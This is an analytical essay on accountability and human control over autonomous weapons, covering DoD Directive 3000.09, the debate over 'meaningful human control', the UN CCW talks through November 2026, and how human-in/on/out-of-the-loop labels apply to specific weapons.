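A human subordinate can follow a short order because he fills in what it leaves out. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, points out that military training assumes common sense, flexibility and the basic morality that people acquire by growing up in a society. A machine has only its code and its training data. Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. The figure measures how well the image fits the robot's model, so it could be high even if the enemy had put out cardboard wheels as a decoy. The wingman's confidence that it had found an enemy fighter would also measure fit to a model.

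Subordinates can also refuse orders, and soldiers have a duty to refuse those that are clearly criminal. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested a similar check for machines, a program that blocks the option to fire unless the attack complies with the law and the rules of engagement. This might prevent some unlawful attacks, but a commander who controls the software can have the block removed, without the persuasion or threats that human soldiers would require. Human Rights Watch warned in 2012 that robots without emotions would be more likely to obey repressive rulers.

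The law of war also relies on the threat of punishment, which cannot deter a machine. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable for a subordinate's crimes if they had effective control over him, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Crootof thinks it would be unjust to convict commanders for a machine's acts that they could neither predict nor punish. Others would change the doctrine, including Ohlin (2016), who argued in *The Combatant's Stance* for a graduated scheme of criminal liability for commanders whose autonomous weapons commit war crimes.

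None of this shows that a machine must fight worse than a soldier. Heller (2023) observes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons depends on their not being human, and he challenges such critiques. A weapon may avoid hitting civilians without understanding why it should. But a commander who gives a machine an order by intent relies on it to interpret the order, and a lack of understanding matters a great deal for that.

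### The case for calling it a tool

A tool doesn't need to understand anything, because its user does the understanding. This is the word's main attraction for people such as DiNapoli, who insists that AI must remain a tool in war. If the wingman is a tool, nobody can excuse the passengers' deaths by saying that the aircraft made a bad decision.

The tool view fits what governments have agreed so far. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), the states that discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations accepted in 2019 that "human responsibility" for using them "must be retained". The tool view also gives commanders something practical to do. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that lawyers should focus less on the technology itself and more on when a commander has to take greater care.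 An autonomous wingman that often mistakes airliners for fighters may be acceptable over an ocean where civil flights have stopped, but a commander who sends it into a busy air corridor is careless.

The usual objection to calling these machines tools is that the word understates what they do. A landmine also acts without its owner, but Crootof explains that it does not select a target, because it responds predictably to a preset trigger. An autonomous weapon selects its target using information it gathers after launch, so its behaviour may surprise the person who sent it, especially if it meets other machines that are also hard to predict.

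This weakens the claim that calling the wingman a tool keeps people responsible, though the wingman can still be one. International criminal law generally requires intent or recklessness. If a commander uses an autonomous weapon with reasonable care and it unexpectedly destroys an airliner, Crootof concludes that the commander is not criminally liable and that the law would treat the deaths as an accident of war. A government that calls the machine a tool and affirms human responsibility may therefore have nobody to prosecute.

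### Four legal analogies

Crootof asks which existing body of law would apply to an autonomous weapon if lawyers treated it as one of four familiar things. Two correspond to the tool and the soldier under command. The other two are children and animals, which can act unpredictably in war without being criminally liable.

| Analogy | Rules it would bring in | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish between targets; legal review before use | No settled way to review a machine that learns after review; nobody criminally liable for accidents |
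| Combatant | Duties to distinguish targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions; training and punishment | Training assumes common sense; punishment has no effect |
| Child soldier | A ban on using them | The ban exists to protect children from war, which is no reason to protect a machine |
| Animal | Hardly any | There is almost no law to borrow |

Whether a machine is classed as a weapon or a combatant can decide whether using it is lawful. A weapon is acceptable if someone can use it against lawful targets only. A combatant must personally tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and in 2018 Crootof thought that autonomous weapons could not. She therefore found the same machine lawful as a weapon but unlawful as a combatant. *Robot Soldiers v. Autonomous Weapons*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, similarly argues that the case for a precautionary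 rule against these machines depends a great deal on whether people see them as robot soldiers or as a category of weapon.

Both sides of the debate use whichever analogy helps them, as Crootof admits she has done. Campaigners for a ban compare the machines to soldiers when they argue that robots cannot show mercy or answer for crimes, and to weapons when they point out that states have banned weapons before. Their opponents say that the machines are weapons people can use lawfully, but also that they are better than soldiers because they don't get tired or seek revenge.

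Changing the analogy can be legitimate. It makes sense to treat a self-driving truck as a vehicle when setting speed limits, though it may be more like a driver or an employee when a court decides who pays for an accident. Officials could likewise treat the wingman as a weapon when they review its design, while its commander borrows from mission command when writing its orders. But Crootof argues that no analogy determines who is liable when an autonomous weapon does something unforeseen, and that answering that question will require new law. All four analogies also suggest a single body, although an autonomous weapon may be malware or a network of sensors and robots.

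### Who answers for the wingman

Kendall's football comparison is helpful here because many plays contain a condition. A player may have to run downfield unless a defender breaks through towards the quarterback, in which case he stays to block and is still following the play. Similarly, something in the wingman's software made the aircraft stop jamming to defend the pilot. To decide whether the aircraft left its task, an investigator would need to know whether the task included a condition for switching to defence, and who knew about it.

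Suppose the pilot and his commander approved the condition, had read test reports showing that the wingman sometimes mistook airliners for fighters, and knew that civil flights were using the area. They are then responsible whether the wingman is described as a teammate, a subordinate or a tool, and they may have been reckless enough for a court to convict them. The failed link is no defence, because they sent the aircraft out knowing what it might do without one. When the aircraft fired, it was an autonomous weapon system under Directive 3000.09, because it had selected and engaged a target without further intervention by an operator.

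If the developers knew about the confusion but left it out of their reports, the pilot could not have foreseen the attack. Calling the machine a teammate unhelpfully draws attention to the pilot, who was in the air nearby but out of contact and could easily become Elish's moral crumple zone. Calling it a subordinate draws attention to whoever was in command. Devitt suggests as a general rule that the higher commander should understand the directive for every autonomous system under him and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it. But by her own conditions, the commander is not morally responsible either if the developers withheld the relevant facts. The developers are, and neither metaphor includes them.

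In the hardest case, everybody was careful. The engineers tested the aircraft thoroughly and the commander set sensible limits, but a combination of weather, radar reflections and a damaged sensor still produced a mistake that nobody could have expected. If the condition that made the wingman turn back came from training and not from a written rule, engineers may not be able to find it. Crootof proposes making the state strictly liable for the harm, so that the passengers' families would not have to prove that the pilot, the commander or an engineer had done anything wrong.

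## Human judgement and human control as standards

In the wingman example, the commander's responsibility depended much more on what he knew about the aircraft and what he had approved than on his position when it fired. Some lawyers, officials and campaigners therefore want a rule that states how good the human involvement in an attack must be, without specifying the person's place in the loop. American policy sets one such standard, requiring weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Campaigners and many governments have asked for a competing standard, "meaningful human control".

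### The text of Directive 3000.09

The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise it again. The Directive requires human judgement for all the weapons it covers, and sorts them into three categories that determine whether senior officials must review a weapon.

| Category | What the weapon does | Senior review |
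|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets, while an operator can intervene and halt engagements | Required, except for some defences against incoming attacks |
| Autonomous | Once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | Required, except for some non-lethal uses against equipment |

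Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones, because they too can attack without further input. The 2012 text of the Directive used "human-supervised" and "human operator" where the 2023 text uses "operator-supervised" and "operator". The change probably doesn't reduce human involvement, because the Directive defines an operator as a person.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop. The match is imperfect because the Directive's categories depend on who selected the target. Chapa illustrates this with the AMRAAM missile. Under both versions of the Directive, a homing missile is semi-autonomous if its crew uses it in a way that makes it likely to find only the target they chose, so the classification depends partly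 on the pilot's tactics. The missile remains semi-autonomous even if it hits a second aircraft that the pilot did not select.

The term "specific target group" is also unclear. The Directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks, one could say that the operator selected them as members of the group, or that the drones are now selecting targets themselves. On the second view, the swarm is an autonomous weapon and should have had a senior review.

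That review happens twice, before formal development and before the armed forces field the weapon. The reviewers are the under secretary for policy, an under secretary responsible for research or acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (since 2023, the vice chairman). Among other things, they check that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask the operator. The 2023 text also requires it to stay within the intended area. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The Directive doesn't ban any of the three categories.

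### Why "appropriate" has no definition

The Directive does not specify how much judgement is appropriate. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment and purpose, the time available and how the weapon might fail.

Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, accepts in *We Shot the Wrong People* that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he rejects them for close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he thinks only a person can judge which. He argues from his own experience. In Afghanistan in 2009, his radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and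 two Rangers were wounded. The incident is awkward evidence for his conclusion, since human judgement failed with almost every advantage. It better supports having someone who can answer for a decision, because Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his.

Officials could use a flexible standard to call almost any level of judgement appropriate. The Directive partly addresses this worry through requirements that an inspector could check. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's interface readily, as DiNapoli and Wood (2026) both note. The weapon must also give clear feedback on its status, and operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The armed forces must have adequate training and doctrine for a new autonomous weapon before they field it. These requirements make good judgement possible, but a commander with a well-designed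 weapon and a trained crew can still give a particular strike hardly any thought.

### The "fire button" and meaningful human control

Wood traces "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. In 2013 Moyes called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, and wanted the effort to centre on a robust definition of meaningful human control over "individual attacks". DiNapoli dates the term to 2014, when Article 36 wrote a briefing paper for a UN meeting of experts. That paper brought the phrase into diplomacy, though Moyes had already used it in 2013.

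The paper argued that law and military practice already assume that people control when, where and how weapons are used, and what effects they have. Its example of someone without such control was a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. Nothing happens unless he presses, so the default test puts him in the loop. But he does not know what he is firing at, and Article 36 concluded that his control was not meaningful.

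DiNapoli compares definitions of human control from Article 36, CNAS, the ICRC and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots.

| Organisation | What the person must know | Power to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for Robot Arms Control (2014) | The full situation in the target area, with time to deliberate about the target and likely harm | Required, and it must be rapid |
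| CNAS (2015) | Enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the attack is lawful | Not required |
| Article 36 (2016) | The intended outcome, the technology and the context | Required, as a potential for timely intervention |
| ICRC (2017) | The weapon, its surroundings and how they interact | Required |

DiNapoli thinks that requiring humans to be able to intervene makes the standard too narrow and conflicts with what states already do, since at least 30 countries have defensive systems with some autonomy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because operators of these systems can often stop the next shot, as the Patriot crews did in Iraq. Whether the systems meet the definitions depends on whether operators must be able to intervene before the first shot.

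The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea of human control a theoretical basis in 2018. As Wood explains, they built on an account of moral responsibility in which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism of their own that responds to reasons. Their first condition, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Their second, *tracing*, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

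Suppose the light in Article 36's example comes on whenever a radar detects a fast object. If the object is an airliner, neither the light nor the man at the button responds to this decisive reason not to fire, so tracking fails. Tracing fails too if nobody understood what the radar could distinguish. If an officer knew that the radar could not distinguish airliners from missiles and ordered the man to press the button anyway, the outcome can be traced to the officer. Tracking still fails, so the arrangement lacks meaningful control even though someone is clearly to blame.

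Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because they could not follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to all the morally relevant features of their surroundings. Wood replies that the law expects people, not weapons, to respond to reasons. He adds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls the gun, but uses it with gross negligence. He argues that if not knowing where the bullets will land removed control, a gust of wind would remove it too.

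The shooter in the gun example decides when the gun fires but not whom it hits, so the example changes what is being controlled. Article 36 was also concerned with effects. A marksman who allows for the wind has more control over effects than someone who fires blindly, so this kind of control can come in degrees, and bad weather need not eliminate it. Wood's point about reasons is stronger, but if the "system" includes the people who choose where and when to send a weapon, it can respond to reasons that the weapon itself cannot detect. The tracking condition then rules out only those autonomous weapons whose users' reasons have too little influence on what happens.

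### Testing control over a list of targets

DiNapoli's test is simpler, and he offers it only as a starting point. A system passes if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" its outcomes. He applies the test to an intelligence analyst who has orders to list ten priority targets in an area and asks an AI platform for help, much as someone might ask for a list of restaurants. Like the ground station TITAN, the platform falls outside Directive 3000.09.

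The analyst shapes the list by wording her request carefully. But DiNapoli concludes that if the platform's developers do not understand how it produces its lists, because the design is opaque or they tested it too little, then nobody has meaningful control and the analyst's influence is an illusion.

DiNapoli does not require anyone to explain every calculation. Johannes Kepler worked out how the planets move decades before Isaac Newton explained why, and DiNapoli thinks extensive testing can provide the same kind of understanding of an opaque system. Suppose the developers test the platform on old intelligence and find that it recognises ammunition stores reliably but often mistakes civilian repair shops for vehicle depots. If they tell the analyst, she knows to check every depot on the list and remove the doubtful ones. She then understands the outcome well enough to shape it. She loses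 much of that understanding if her next assignment is a region unlike any in the tests, even though the platform and her job are the same.

The test requires the analyst to have an ability, but she might not use it. If she knows about the repair shops but forwards the list unread, she still satisfies DiNapoli's wording. Wood would probably answer that the standard covers the system and that her negligence is a separate fault. But a commander who wants fewer repair shops bombed needs her to check the list.

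DiNapoli argues that people can control a system by designing and testing it, by taking part in its operation, and by overseeing it. If they do less of one, they must do more of the others. He compares this to a father who has taught his own child for years and trusts the child to stop at the kerb, but who may have to take a neighbour's child by the hand. By this reasoning, the C-RAM gun could be under meaningful control even in its fully automatic mode, because engineers have decided in advance what counts as an incoming round.

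DiNapoli acknowledges that the ICRC has doubted whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when the weapon selects and attacks targets. This doubt is reasonable because testing covers the conditions the testers thought of, whereas someone present may notice one that nobody expected if, like Petrov, they have the time and the information.

A further objection is that people cannot control systems that process more data than anyone could check. DiNapoli answers that a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument. The comparison works because a conductor can hear a wrong note. The analyst can detect a wrong entry on the list only if she can compare it with evidence that did not come from the platform.

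### Limits set before launch

Wood goes further than DiNapoli and thinks that limits set beforehand can be enough, as with his office thermostat. He accuses some advocates of meaningful human control of proposing a "ban in disguise". If people must control each attack while it happens, every off-the-loop weapon is impermissible by definition, including some anti-missile defences that few people object to. The charge of disguise is unfair to Human Rights Watch, which stated openly in 2016 that only a ban could guarantee such control. But Wood is right that the case against off-the-loop weapons then rests mostly on the definition.

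His own case starts with an anti-tank weapon that finds targets with radar and by sensing engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its users can respond to this weakness before launch in several ways:

- They can keep it away from building sites and farmland.
- They can launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working but enemy tanks may still be in the field.
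- They can give it a short range and set it to switch itself off after an hour.
- They can set the combination of sensor readings that it must detect before it attacks.

Each limit removes possible mistakes, and together they leave the weapon able to do little except what its users intended. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control over the policy loop is what matters. A weapon used this way is "will-extending" rather than "will-offloading", because it carries out its user's decision.

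Armed forces already use weapons they cannot recall, such as anti-tank mines and long-range artillery shells, so contemporaneous control cannot be necessary for every lawful attack. Wood also points out that an "attack" in the law of war can be an operation larger than a single strike. This helps his opponents too, because a rule requiring human control of individual attacks might then permit his anti-tank weapon if people planned the operation carefully.

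It is harder to say how long such limits remain good enough. A shell is in the air for a minute or so, and the target area usually changes little in that time. Within an hour, though, a farmer might move his harvester in the dark to save it from the shelling. Wood accepts that users need to take more precautions as the distance and delay between launch and impact grow, but he does not say when precautions stop being sufficient. He also assumes that users act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. His example is also favourable, because a tank is fairly easy to recognise. A weapon that targets people would have to spare soldiers who are surrendering or wounded, and no choice of place or time can ensure that none are there.

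Wood shows that off-the-loop weapons can be under meaningful control in some conditions. The American standard and DiNapoli's test both allow for this, but a standard that always requires the power to intervene rules it out.

### Is "meaningful" the problem?

Some people who want stricter control would also give up the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Holland Michel (2026) blames the word "meaningful" for much of the failure to agree on international rules. To supporters of a ban, he writes, it implies a human hand on the trigger. To others, an engineer who programs part of the targeting software already exercises some of the control. He also thinks the word is too passive, because a force can install a kill switch and appoint a responsible officer without requiring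 anyone to pay attention. The analyst who forwards her list unread is an example of this.

He would prefer "mindful" human control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and aware of how tiredness or bias may affect their judgement. An interface could support this by making users check with another source that no civilians are near a target before they approve an attack. After an accident, investigators could also ask whether the user had been attentive or had trusted the AI uncritically.

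The cross-check is a useful proposal whatever one calls the standard. But "mindful" leaves out too much to replace "meaningful", because a supervisor can watch a weapon with complete attention and still have no way to stop it. Holland Michel also claims that nobody can rush a mindful act, which would make the standard very hard to apply to missile defence. Although he calls it measurable, he doesn't say how to measure it.

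DiNapoli defends vague wording. He quotes the legal scholar Charlie Trumbull, who points out that the law of war already contains open standards, such as the duty to take "all feasible precautions", and that states clarify them through practice. DiNapoli also compares meaningful human control to the "reasonable person" of accident law. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because courts have decided what a reasonable person would do in many accident cases, while military targeting decisions are often secret and seldom reach a court.

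### Control and judgement in the UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through its protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of autonomous weapons. The United States preferred the word "judgment" and, according to DiNapoli, has repeatedly rejected proposals for meaningful human control. In a 2018 working paper, the United States kept referring to "manual control", which DiNapoli considers too narrow a reading of "control".

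Judgement and control mean different things. A person at the fire button can control whether a weapon fires without exercising judgement. A commander who thinks carefully before launching an unpredictable weapon exercises judgement but has little control over what follows. A rule that requires only one of them could permit a case in which the other is missing or weak.

The negotiators, the group of governmental experts (GGE), eventually combined the two standards in drafts that refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suspects that they dropped "meaningful" because some states had come to see it as too political. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 draft that would have prohibited weapons operating without such judgement and control.

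The old dispute continued under the new phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the group's Dutch chair asked delegates whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects its target. Wood's argument depends on the answer being yes. Delegates were still debating the phrase that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), but 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states by August 2026.

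Paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft, which the ICRC (2026) welcomed in a working paper, required human judgement and control and listed four specific measures for exercising them. Another paragraph of the draft prohibited weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. A third required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes, the final version omitted references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, and ethical considerations. It also covers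 only the law of war, whereas earlier drafts covered international law as a whole.

These cuts matter for any standard that relies on understanding. Wood recommends setting limits before launch, and users need a fairly predictable weapon to set them well. DiNapoli counts design and testing as one of the three ways to exercise control. States can still require both in their own policies, as the United States does in Directive 3000.09, but the agreed text now puts less pressure on other states to do the same.

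The agreed words could also be read in different ways. According to a United Nations transcript of the last September meeting, Türkiye said it could join the consensus on the understanding that "control" and "human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Supporters of meaningful human control had wanted the words to create such a standard.

### The review conference of November 2026

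The parties to the convention took up the experts' text at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reported that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol.

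The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate one, although 163 states had supported such a mandate in a General Assembly committee the month before.

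This outcome counts against Holland Michel's diagnosis. The drafts had dropped "meaningful" by late 2024, and in September 2026 the experts agreed on a text about human control and judgement without adopting "mindful" or any other precise term. Vague wording may even have helped them agree, since Türkiye could accept the text by attaching its own interpretation. In November the main obstacle was whether the rules would be binding, which a more precise term would not have resolved. His argument about what comes next is stronger, because states would have to decide under a binding protocol whether control before launch is enough.

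Some observers and former military officials quoted by InfoCom think governments should prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single state could block an agreement. Supporters of a treaty could then restore the requirements dropped from the September text, but the United States, Russia and Israel could refuse to join.

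## How one label covers different weapons and different degrees of control

Officials will have to apply whatever rules states agree on to particular machines, and many will begin by asking whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. The question helps only if people label the same machine the same way, but writers have given one well-known gun all three labels.

### One gun, three labels

The American Security Project uses the Phalanx, a radar-guided ship's gun, as its example of a weapon with a human on the loop. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, classes both the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence system as weapons with a human out of the loop. According to the entry, a human may be able to control these weapons, but people monitor and react far too slowly to match the machine. Martin (2007), in *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery,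 and Mortars*, a presentation for the manufacturer, Raytheon, used the third label as well, listing "Man-in-the-Loop, Autonomous or Integrated Operation" among the gun's benefits.

All three sources are accurate about what the gun does, but each covers a different aspect of it. The American Security Project covers whether a person may intervene, *Warfare* covers whether they could do so in time, and Martin lists the settings a customer can choose.

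"Semi-autonomous" causes a similar problem. Just Security roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category to a human in the loop, whereas *Warfare* uses "semi-autonomous" as another name for on-the-loop systems. One of its examples is a self-aiming rifle that times its own shots but works only after a human has selected the target. This rifle would be semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 because an operator chose the target. It also has a human in the loop under the default test, because the rifle never fires if the human does nothing. *Warfare* puts the human on the loop because the machine controls when the rifle fires.

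The Directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, so a legislator who learned the term from *Warfare* might wrongly conclude that the Pentagon exempts weapons that a human only supervises.

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect people to end up having no role in the battle itself and instead analysing and improving the AI's strategies offline, during training. They call this arrangement "human-on-the-loop" and compare it to competitions in the computer game StarCraft, where programmers improve a program between matches. Under this definition, a force could truthfully promise a human on the loop even if nobody was watching the weapon.

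Even "out of the loop" can describe someone who is supervising. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, a computer flies the F/A-18 fighter because manual corrections make a crash more likely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) quotes the Navy's flight manual, which tells pilots to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while closely monitoring the launch. Most writers on weapons would call this pilot "on the loop."

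A government could settle these disputes by keeping to one definition, but it would still need to know whether the weapons that share a label under that definition have much else in common.

### Six weapons compared

The table below compares six weapons. The "loop" is the cycle of selecting a target and attacking it. C-RAM is the US Army's land version of the Phalanx, and its entries describe the mode in which a person approves each target. The others are drones that fly to a target and explode on it. Most of them are loitering munitions, which can circle over an area while they search.

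| Weapon | What the human selects | If the human does nothing | What the human sees | Time to intervene | If the link fails | Where the limit on autonomy lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RAM | Which detected rounds to fire at | It holds fire | Radar data and an infrared picture | Seconds | No approval arrives, so it holds fire | In its setting and orders |
| Harpy | When and where to launch | It attacks radars that it detects | Nothing, if it runs autonomously | None, if it runs autonomously | It needs no link to attack | Disputed: it is unclear whether any force has used it autonomously |
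| Kargu-2 | Disputed: the target, or only the mission | Disputed: no attack, or an attack | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed: it may have attacked without one | Disputed |
| Switchblade 600 (earlier versions) | The target | No attack | The view needed to pilot it | Until the final dive | It can still pursue the selected target | In its design and in how crews fly it |
| Altius | Whether to attack a target the drone has found | Reportedly no attack | The target the drone has found | Not stated | Not stated | Reportedly in its settings and orders |
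| V2U | Reportedly only the launch | Reportedly an attack | Reportedly nothing it depends on | None reported | It reportedly carries on | No limit reported |

The entries for the Kargu-2, Switchblade, Altius and V2U rely on Just Security's account, and some of its sources had an interest in how the weapons were portrayed. The description of the Russian V2U comes from Ukrainian intelligence. The claim that an operator must approve each Altius attack comes from the head of Anduril, the American company that makes the weapon.

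C-RAM is the best evidence that the label does not identify the hardware, because the land and naval versions are almost the same machine but have different labels. According to Martin, the mount of the land-based gun shares 99.9 per cent of its hardware with the current naval version. Defense One (2025) reports that the naval gun fires at fast incoming objects without human permission or input. *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012), an article for the US Army, explains that an operator certifies the target when the gun is used on land.

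They have good reasons for this. Kunstmann (2025) writes in the US Navy's *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the gun's automated responses are meant to be faster than human reactions. According to Raytheon's *Last line of defense*, a Phalanx stopped a Houthi cruise missile seconds before it would have hit the USS *Gravely*, with more than 300 sailors on board. A ship in open water also has few bystanders nearby. A base on land may have friendly helicopters overhead and a town next to it, so a mistaken shot is more likely to kill someone the Army wants to protect.

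The Altius drone can have one label in its marketing and another in use. It can recognise and track targets by itself and coordinate with other drones, and Just Security notes that Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision whenever the drone finds a potential target, which puts the operator in the loop. If he was right, a commander might need only an order and a change of settings to put the operator back on the loop, as advertised.

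The Altius and the Switchblade 600 both have a human in the loop, but their operators do different work. The Switchblade's operator largely pilots the drone, selects the target and gives up control only for the final dive. The Altius's operator judges a target that software has already found. If there is an ambulance beside the target, the Switchblade's operator may notice it while flying the drone in, but the Altius's operator depends much more on what the drone presents, and its software may overlook the ambulance.

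A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya's civil war against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the weapon was fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, rejects this and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. If the Kargu-2 has more than one mode, both accounts could be true of the product, but not of an attack in which no operator was connected.

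The Israeli Harpy was designed in the early 1990s to detect and destroy radars by itself, but Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, caution that it is unclear whether any force has used it in an autonomous mode. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that companies advertise most of them as having a human in the loop who authorises each strike, monitors the drone over a two-way link and can call off the attack. Advertisements are weak evidence of how soldiers use a weapon, and Bode and Watts ask states to publish more because the public record contains so little about the quality of human control.

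Once readers know the operating mode, they can usually use the label to predict the third column of the table, which covers the same question as the default test. The label is a poor guide to the other columns. Someone who hears only that a drone has a human in the loop cannot tell who found the target, what the operator could see or what happens under jamming.

### When the link fails

Jamming can change a weapon's label during a single flight. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of "last mile" autonomy, in which a weapon finishes an attack by itself. One kind chooses its final target within limits people set beforehand, while the other takes over only when the operator loses contact. The Ukrainian company TAF Drones sells a module of the second kind, which it says can hit a moving target after communication fails.

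Suppose an operator selects a truck and the link fails five seconds later. If the drone continues to the same truck, a human still chose the target, and under the Directive the weapon remains semi-autonomous. If the truck disappears under trees and the drone picks another one, no human chose the vehicle it destroys, so the drone has become autonomous during its flight. Its maker could call this an emergency function, but where the enemy jams most radio links, drones may regularly lose contact with their operators.

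Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 combined human control with machine autonomy. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens before small drones struck airfields deep inside Russia. The drones could adjust their course after losing the signal, and identify and prioritise targets with their own cameras. The label "human in the loop" describes the operators' choice of target groups, but does not specify how much the drones decided within each group.

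In these cases a buyer also needs to know how reliably the weapon recognises objects, which no loop label covers. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software trained on more than 800,000 images. They calculate that this many frames would make 3.7 to 9.25 hours of video, depending on the frame rate, and wonder whether that is enough. The comparison is unfair because 800,000 carefully chosen images could show far more variety than nine hours of film. But they are right to ask for evidence of reliability, which the number of images cannot provide without test results.

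### Software that proposes the targets

Much military AI is not in a weapon at all. Wood and colleagues want people to stop debating "AI" as though it were one technology, and to name the kind of system they mean. Their taxonomy, which they call loose, has four main groups:

- Decision support includes software that processes intelligence and software that recommends targets.
- Autonomous targeting covers last-mile autonomy, machines that plan and carry out a whole mission, and swarms.
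- Process optimisation includes maintenance, aerial refuelling and wargames.
- Bureaucratic tools search through regulations or draft emails and reports.

The taxonomy is useful because the groups can fail in different ways. Software that searches regulations may leave out a legal term, while a swarm may behave in ways its operators cannot follow. However, the taxonomy sorts machines by their job and does not describe what the people around them do. Wood and colleagues set aside how forces use each system, though they acknowledge that context usually matters more than the system itself. The C-RAM gun and the naval Phalanx would fall into the same group, even though only one waits for approval.

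The German company Helsing tested a program called Centaur in a Gripen fighter against another Gripen with a human pilot. The program flew and fought by itself while a human on board supervised, so its name is misleading under the taxonomy, where "centaur" means a human directing a machine.

The label "human in the loop" is least informative for the group of systems that recommend targets. Israel's Lavender system gives people a risk score based on such things as their phone calls, online contacts and how often they move house, and ranks them as possible targets. Another Israeli system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures. Israel says that a human must approve every lethal or destructive action. If so, both systems keep a human in the loop of selecting and attacking, but the label would also fit a forward observer who finds a tank with binoculars and calls for artillery fire.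 The observer can see the tank, whereas the officer who approves a name from Lavender sees a conclusion drawn from records that somebody else collected.

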